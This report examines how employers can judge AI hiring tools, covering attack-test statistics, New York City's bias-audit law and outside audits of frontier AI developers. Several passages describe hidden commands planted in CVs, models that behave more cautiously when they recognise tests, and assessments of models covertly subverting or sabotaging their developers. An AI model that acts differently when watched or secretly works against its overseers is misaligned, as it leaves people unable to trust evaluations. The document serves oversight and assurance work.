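
| Similarity (ρ) | Effective sample | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in 100,000 conversations |
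|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 0.1 | 459 | 0.65% | 650 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |

Even a weak similarity (ρ = 0.1) cuts the effective sample by more than nine-tenths. If every attack fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results, because they are all the same, and has to judge it from how the variants were made. A vendor that advertises 5,000 attacks should therefore be able to say how many different attacks that number includes.

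### When real use differs from the test

These bounds apply to the assistant's daily work only if the test prompts resemble what applicants send. Most applicants ask about salary or holidays and don't attack the assistant. If one in 1,000 of its 100,000 daily conversations contains an attack, the assistant faces 100 attacks a day. At a failure rate of 0.06%, it would fail about once every 17 days, instead of the 60 times a day expected if every conversation were an attack.

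The measured failure rate can also understate the risk, because people who want to cheat do not pick their prompts at random from AIUC's library. An applicant who finds a wording that works can post it on a forum, and a thousand others can paste it into their CVs by the next morning. The failure rate for that wording may be close to 100%, however many other attacks the assistant resisted.

The assistant may also fail when nobody is attacking it, for instance when given a 12-page academic CV or a question in broken English. If the testers never tried such inputs, their results can't be used to estimate how often it fails on them.

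AIUC models its scenarios on real incidents and keeps adding to them, so its tests should be good at catching known tricks but are likely to be worse at catching ones that no one has used yet. Human testers who invent attacks as they go can cover part of this gap. The vendor could cover more of it by giving them a sample of real conversations with the personal details removed.

### When the product changes after the test

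If the vendor releases 18 versions a year, four or five will come out between quarterly tests. Any of them could undo a defence that worked in the last test. For example, rewriting the assistant's instructions to make it friendlier may also make it more likely to follow a stranger's commands.

AIUC gives the Financial Stability Board sound advice on when to reassess a product. It lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a different model version, edited instructions, new data sources, wider permissions and a different group of customers. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts, provided the company can show that the rest has not changed.

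This was a recommendation to financial regulators. AIUC-1 itself requires the vendor to decide which changes need approval and to name an approver for each kind, who can be the vendor's own employee. AIUC suggests including new models, added or removed safeguards, and other changes that move test performance by about 10%. If the vendor switches models the day after a quarterly test, almost three months may pass before an outsider attacks the new version.

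An employer can deal with this in the contract by requiring the vendor to give notice before it changes the model and to provide the results of a new test on the attacks most relevant to hiring.

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, and the January 2026 revision altered dozens of requirements and added many on voice agents, according to Mindgard. This lets AIUC respond to new attacks faster than ISO could. But two vendors whose certificates date from December and July may have met rather different requirements, so a buyer comparing them needs to know the version of the standard as well as the date.

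### When the model recognises the test

A test predicts how a product will behave only if the product behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls, which it reduced on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do that, but a language model may learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

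In 2026, developers and outside testers reported that some leading models showed signs of recognising when they were being evaluated, and that some newer models did so more often than earlier ones. An applicant called "Test User 14" would be an obvious clue, and a CV that is perfect except for one crude hidden command might be another. If the model behaves more cautiously when it detects such clues, the test will make the assistant look safer than it is.

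More trials do not solve this problem. If the assistant resists attacks only when it recognises them as tests, even a million clean results would not show how it behaves with real applicants.

AIUC attacks the live product, which removes some of the clues that would reveal a test in an artificial environment. Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But AIUC warns that this reasoning may not reflect the steps the model took, so finding no such remarks is weak evidence that the model did not detect the test.

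A better test is one that is hard to tell from ordinary work. With the employer's agreement, a tester could mix a few doctored CVs in with the real ones over several weeks and remove them before a recruiter acts on the ranking. If the assistant fails more often on these than it did in the formal test, the employer should not rely on the formal result.

### How Evolv's test became a sales claim

The American company Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools and stadiums. A centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested them in 2021, and Evolv promoted the favourable published results. In 2022 the BBC reported on a fuller, private version of the findings, in which the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. Evolv argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. That is a fair concern, but a school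 that read only the public version could not have known that the scanner had missed large knives.

The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, alleging that it had deceived customers by claiming that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the FTC, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing in October 2022. The school made its scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

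The settlement required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It also bars Evolv from misrepresenting how accurately its scanners detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms, or the results of any tests. Evolv said the case concerned its past marketing language, not the value of its scanners.

The FTC's case was about Evolv's advertising, not the university's work. Even testers who do their job properly may have no control over which of their findings reach a buyer. The recruiting vendor's brochure might say "Resisted 5,000 attacks in independent testing". That could be true of the final retest even if 200 attacks had succeeded in the first round. Before relying on the claim, the employer should ask for the full report, including the faults the vendor has since fixed. If the vendor fears that the details would help attackers, it can share them under a confidentiality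 agreement, as it does with its SOC 2 report.

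## Auditing hiring tools for bias under New York City's law

ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 tests are optional for the recruiting vendor, but employers in New York City have less choice about checking the vendor's fourth claim, that its assistant's screening is not biased. Since July 2023 the city has enforced the City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which forbids employers to screen applicants with certain software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software.

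### What an employer has to do

The employer or employment agency that uses the software, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit and breaks the law if it is missing or out of date. The vendor can still arrange the audit. In one example from the city's rules, a vendor does this at an employer's request, giving an auditor hiring data from several customers.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, wrote rules that exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who are employed by the vendor or the employer during the audit, or who have a financial interest in either. The rules do not stop the vendor from paying the auditor.

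The employer must publish these facts on the jobs section of its website:

- the date of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data
- the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each group
- the number of applicants whose sex, race or ethnicity is unknown

Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process. Applicants can ask for one, but the rules do not require the employer to provide it.

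The New York City Council capped the penalty at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000 for the missing audit.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes very poor figures has complied and may keep using the tool. In an example in the rules, an invented employer's software scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women get a high score at only a third of the rate of the top groups, but the example includes no instruction to fix the software or stop using it. Other laws still forbid discrimination, so a rejected applicant might use the published figures in a lawsuit.

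The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. The assistant could rank every applicant over 55 last without affecting the required figures.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The law's central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates it for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women.

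Suppose an employer used the assistant on 200 men and 200 women, and invited 60 men and 44 women to an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the ratio for women is 0.22/0.30, or 0.73. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This convention, known as the four-fifths rule, is not the legal test for discrimination, and one of those agencies calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

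The gap could still be due to chance. The usual test compares the difference between the two rates with the difference that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, and p is the overall selection rate (104 of 400, or 26%). So z is 0.08/0.044, or about 1.8. A difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, so this one is not. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time.

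The result depends heavily on the number of applicants:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 44 of 200 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 600 of 2,000 | 440 of 2,000 | 0.73 | 5.8 |
| 6,000 of 20,000 | 5,400 of 20,000 | 0.90 | 6.6 |

With 2,000 applicants of each sex, chance no longer plausibly explains a ratio of 0.73. With 20,000, even a ratio of 0.90 is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it satisfies the four-fifths rule.

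Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it has the burden of proof. In the case of the 400 applicants, whichever side had that burden would lose, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.52 to 1.03. A critic couldn't prove that the assistant disadvantages women, since the interval includes 1, and a vendor couldn't prove that the ratio was at least 0.8, since the interval extends below that. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to prove either claim, so the problem doesn't arise under it.

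Because the assistant ranks applicants, its auditor might treat it as a scoring tool. For scoring tools, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and 25 of each score above the median. The ratio between the groups' rates is 1.00. But if the recruiter reads only the top ten applications, and eight are from men, the recruiter reads 16% of the men's applications and 4% of the women's, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-offs. An employer should ask for the ratio at the cut-off its recruiters use.

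### Pooling data from several employers

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps when each has only a few applicants, but it can hide a problem at one of them:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Other employers | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 522 of 1,800 (29%) | 0.97 |
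| All employers | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 566 of 2,000 (28.3%) | 0.94 |

The employer could post the 0.94 on its website and comply with the law.

Pooling employers' data can also create a gap that exists at none of them. If an engineering firm selects 40% of its 400 male applicants and 40% of its 100 female applicants, and a charity selects 10% of its 100 male applicants and 10% of its 400 female applicants, each selects men and women at the same rate. Together, though, they select 170 of 500 men and 80 of 500 women. The women's selection rate is 0.47 times the men's because most of the women applied to the charity, which selects a smaller share of its applicants.

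Employers may rely on a pooled audit only if they gave the auditor their own data or have never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for an employer's share of the data, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found identical results in audits posted by different employers, and think it likely that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies published the same analyses of tools sold by HireVue. The law allows this, but an applicant to JetBlue might reasonably think the figures describe JetBlue's own hiring.

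### Applicants who leave the question blank

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The rules leave these applicants out of the ratios and require only that the employer publish how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much these applicants could matter. If x applicants are missing, they assume that all of them might belong to one group and calculate the limits of its selection rate:

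- lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)
- highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose another 50 people applied to the employer in the example without stating their sex. If all were women, the women's selection rate could be from 44/250 (17.6%), if none of them were selected, to 94/250 (37.6%), if all were. Divided by the men's 30%, that gives a ratio between 0.59 and 1.25. Women's actual disadvantage could therefore be much larger than the reported 0.73 indicates, or there could be none.

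An auditor can easily narrow this range by checking how many of the 50 were selected. If 13 were, and the men's rate is still held at 30%, the ratio must be between 0.62 and 0.89. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish this count, which the law does not require.

Of the published audits the researchers collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8. Where the number of missing applicants was known, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of them belonged to the group in question, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

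### What the published audits are like

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no central register. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

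In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. These results are compatible, because a full audit has about 20 ratios that can fall below 1. If each independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Some of the low ratios will come from tiny groups, in which one more interview changes the result, so a reader should check how many applicants are behind a low ratio before accusing anyone of bias.

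If there is too little real hiring data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which can be invented. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another report's test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Such an audit may not measure how the tool treats real people.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor could choose its own.

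Eticas, a company that sells software for these audits, reached similar conclusions from its own reading of published reports. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect from the mix of applicants that some of the data did not come from New York. They do not say how many audits they read, so this is better treated as an experienced auditor's impression than as a measurement. They also overstate the problem when they say that companies could use any dataset. The rules require real hiring data where there is enough of it, although that data can be old or come from another city.

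They also object that auditors are allowed to omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native Hawaiians and American Indians each make up well under 2% of New York's population. Auditors must still publish the group's selection rate and number of applicants, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio, though few applicants would know how.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino warn that auditors depend on data supplied by the company under audit. If the recruiting vendor in the example deleted the records of 20 rejected women, the women's selection rate would rise from 22% to 24.4% and the ratio from 0.73 to 0.81. An auditor who received only the finished spreadsheet might not notice. They propose that regulators examine a small random share of audited systems in depth and run the software themselves.

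Auditors whom Groves and others interviewed about working under the law also said they had trouble getting the data they needed. Some feared that the law's loose wording would let dishonest companies pick favourable data, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but these auditors earn money from the law and had little reason to invent problems with it.

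### Why so few audits are public

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

Some of the 95% of employers may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rules, the employer must rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a person. An employer that ranks applicants with the software but gives equal weight to a recruiter's reading of each CV could decide it needs no audit. Nobody outside the company can easily check how its recruiters weigh the two.

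The compliance rate is therefore unknown. It could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that had posted audits did. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of a violation.

Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that lawyers may see a small fine for not publishing as less risky than giving evidence to people who might sue. If so, the published audits make hiring tools look less biased than they are overall, because tools with worse ratios are less likely to be included.

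### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, with matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

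The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. These companies had at least tried to comply, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted no audit. It is also unclear how many of the 17 possible violations were real, because DCWP declined to fully investigate all of them.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about such software in the period. This doesn't show that applicants were content, because many would not have known that software had ranked them, particularly if the employer had broken the rule on notices.

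DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, get technical help from the city's technology office, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The second refusal matters more, because rejected applicants can't see the selection rates that would reveal a biased tool.

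### Changes in 2026

The city has since given DCWP more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The agency's commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. In a speech reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws.

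In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and Timko and Schmidt describe such actions as rare. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal inside the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

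In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still listed the law's basic duties as an annual audit, a published summary and a notice to applicants. It also describes different approaches in Illinois and Connecticut. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has measured that effect. Connecticut's law, which starts in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about the software but not to have it audited. However, a Connecticut court may consider an employer's bias testing when it judges a discrimination claim. This would give employers there some reason to pay for a thorough test, whereas a New York City employer can meet its legal duty with the cheapest audit that contains the required figures.

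## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

A New York bias audit describes how the recruiting assistant ranked people in the past, but its future rankings depend partly on the frontier developer that supplies the vendor's language model. If the developer updates the model to make it more helpful, the assistant may start following hidden instructions in CVs that it previously ignored. The vendor will find out only if it repeats its tests.

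The vendor can test the model repeatedly but still cannot see how the developer trained it or how well the developer protects applicants' messages. Someone with access to the developer's records and unreleased models would have to check this for the vendor and the employer.

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Employers have a direct interest in the second and third, which include unreliable answers and the theft of user data. Outside assessors have so far concentrated on extreme dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would secretly work against its developer. An employer can't infer from a good result on those questions that the model treats women's CVs fairly.

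Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because tests of a model can miss bad decisions by the people in charge of it. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Months later, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack. The newspaper's evidence included company emails, which an assessor who only sends prompts to a model would not see.

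### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* describes as a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The White House now lists xAI as SpaceX, its parent company.

The signed text has four commitments, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail. Each company promises to:

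1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems
2. give an internal team the power to make sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended
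4. appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all these people and oversee the repairs

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. The accord applies only to the companies that signed it, which do not include Amazon or Microsoft. If the recruiting vendor rented an Amazon model, the employer could not rely on the accord.

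The third commitment concerns the company's controls, which the accord describes mostly in terms of severe threats. An auditor could find that a developer's monitoring for biological weapons works perfectly and have no reason to check how the developer stores applicants' chat messages. The words "auditor or evaluator" also leave a wide choice, because an evaluator may measure what a model does without saying whether the result is good enough.

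### The deadlines, and what they leave open

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan lists them:

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
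| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The last item is a weaker commitment than the others, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting. The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether the company's controls work, but according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors a model for dangerous behaviour helps to operate the controls, so it would be judging its own work if it also audited them.

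The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. The accord also doesn't require anyone outside the company to see the findings, since the auditors report to the board committee.

The accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. She runs Schellman, which audited Anthropic's AI management system and has a commercial interest in more such work, but the accord's text does omit these definitions. One developer could hire two consultants for two weeks to confirm that its monitoring software is switched on, while another could let a team of twelve read its training records for six months. Both would meet the third commitment,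 and both could tell customers that an independent auditor assesses their safety controls.

The scope of the audits is also undecided, so the companies could leave out models that only their own staff use, or cover one model and not its successor. Common criteria might come from a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The first auditors will probably have started work by then. The companies would also be writing the criteria for their own audits.

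The White House statement, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, names no auditors. OpenAI has come closest to naming its own. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. The assessors will study particular technical questions, and none of the published terms describes a general audit of OpenAI's controls against a standard.

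### What assessors see, and who decides what they publish

Developers usually give assessors access to confidential material under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

METR is a non-profit organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own and whether they could escape human control. Its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of the older kind of arrangement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model before its release, including the written reasoning that ordinary users don't see. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about matters METR could not check, such as whether training had made that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, so readers of the report were relying on OpenAI's answers as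 well as on METR's tests. OpenAI's legal and communications staff then had to approve the report.

The November agreements give assessors more. Depending on the question, OpenAI will let them use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of its models, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer:

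- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning, finding no such signs would be weak evidence that it had not planned any.

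Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's unusually informative publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. For example, if an engineer says her team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, Apollo may publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Such passages are worth looking for in the two reports, because they may be the only trace of an employee's disclosure.

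METR's part of the programme concerns bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI has also worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, and the two have a preliminary agreement for another assessment.

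Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve how they train models. It plans to publish some of those findings. This is useful safety work, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. It also gives a relying party much less than Apollo's reports should.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. On 12 September, Altman committed OpenAI to matching Anthropic's pledge to take in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Under the November agreements, the assessors instead get access to selected material for selected questions. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

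A more basic limitation for the employer is that these first assessments cover models during training and in use by OpenAI's own staff. The model that ranks applicants may be an older or smaller one that none of the four teams examines. A recruiting vendor could truthfully write in its brochure that "OpenAI's models undergo independent assessment" even if none of those assessments covered the model in its product.

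The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models that developers voluntarily give it access to, often before release. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. It passes its findings to the developer and publishes a selection, leaving out material that is commercially sensitive or could affect national security. If an employer finds no published result for a model, the institute may have found no problem, withheld what it found, or never tested the model.

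### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

An assessor can also review a developer's own safety argument. Some developers publish risk reports that describe a model's dangers and explain why the developer considers them acceptable. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means that the model secretly acts against the people it works for, such as by planting a fault in code it writes for them. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

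METR agreed with that conclusion but thought some of the claims supporting it needed stronger evidence. One concern was that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it. METR based its agreement partly on the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before the release would not have had that evidence and might reasonably have been less confident.

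A press release saying only that "independent experts agree that the risk is very low" would be accurate but would omit METR's doubts about the argument. Those doubts matter more for the next model, because evidence from public use does not carry over to a more capable successor, which may also be better at recognising tests.

The review is also narrow. If the recruiting vendor used this model, METR's conclusion would be some reason to think that the model was not deliberately undermining the employer, but a model with no hidden aims can still misjudge a CV because the applicant writes in a second language.

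### Four levels of assurance

A company might use the phrase "independently audited" in a brochure for any of these assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. The levels measure how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions, so a company with serious faults could still have had an audit at a high AAL.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
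|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited confidential information about a particular system, for a limited time | Much of what the company says about the system and how it made it | Whether claims about that system hold up, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | More confidential records, and a view of the company as well as its systems | Less, because the auditor checks more of the company's statements | Whether the company's safety practices as a whole support its claims |
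| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Few assumptions, though a careful deception might still succeed | Whether the claims hold across the company, with high confidence |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, deep enough to detect false or missing evidence | Nothing that could hide a significant deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor on anything that matters |

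Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. By frontier AI they mean systems no more than a year behind the most advanced. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. OpenAI's November agreements have some features of AAL-2, such as internal records and conversations with staff, but each team looks at only part of the company.

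The developer's promise that it does not train models on its business customers' data shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the policy, ask how the company enforces it, and try to make the released model repeat customers' text. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and trace the data that went into several training runs. At AAL-3, the auditor would look for every system through which customers' data could reach a training run, including those nobody had mentioned. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had no secret training runs.

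Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Part of the technical problem is detecting a secret training run. An auditor could compare the computing power the developer's chips supplied in a year with the amount its records account for. If the records account for 97%, the remaining 3% equals eleven days' work by all the chips, which is more than enough to tune a model on customers' messages. To account for the rest, the auditor would need chip records that the developer could not alter, from every data centre it uses, including those it rents.

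The organisational problem is that an auditor with continuous access to everything would be an attractive target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into methods such as using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to hand over, though the auditor would then need a reason to trust that AI. The paper calls for leading companies to run early trials of AAL-3, and later of AAL-4, with auditors and governments.

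An employer can use the levels without waiting for the industry to adopt them. When a vendor mentions an audit of its model's developer, the employer can ask what non-public information the auditor saw and which of the developer's statements the auditor accepted without checking.

### What the law requires

The accord is voluntary, but some frontier developers also have legal duties that involve outside assessors. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

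A company that follows the code's safety chapter must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for serious risks, in addition to running its own tests. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep their information secure, and protect the company's secrets. The White House accord sets no such conditions.

A company can do without outside assessors in two cases. The first is when it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the full process. The second is when it searched early enough and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while assessors are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

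The company sends the outside evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, along with its own report on the model. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. The recruiting vendor's customers may therefore never learn what the evaluators wrote. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without relying on an assessor the company chose.

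California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an outside assessment. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and their protections against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

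A developer covered by SB 53 must follow its own framework and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it writes that outsiders test every major model and then skips one, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. A developer can reduce what it must comply with by promising less, because, as with SOC 2, much of what it can be held to depends on its own wording.

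New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, the amended act requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that oversees developers and can write more detailed rules.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
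|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 |
| Must outsiders assess the model? | Yes, with two exceptions | No | No |
| Qualifications for assessors | Expertise, information security and confidentiality | None | None |
| What the company must disclose | Assessors' reports to the AI Office, sometimes a summary to the public | Its approach to outside assessment, and how far outsiders were involved | Much the same as in California |

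California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The risk that a model ranks thousands of job applicants unfairly falls well outside that definition. An employer can read a developer's framework to see how seriously the company takes outside checks, but the framework is unlikely to cover hiring.

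### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of assessors

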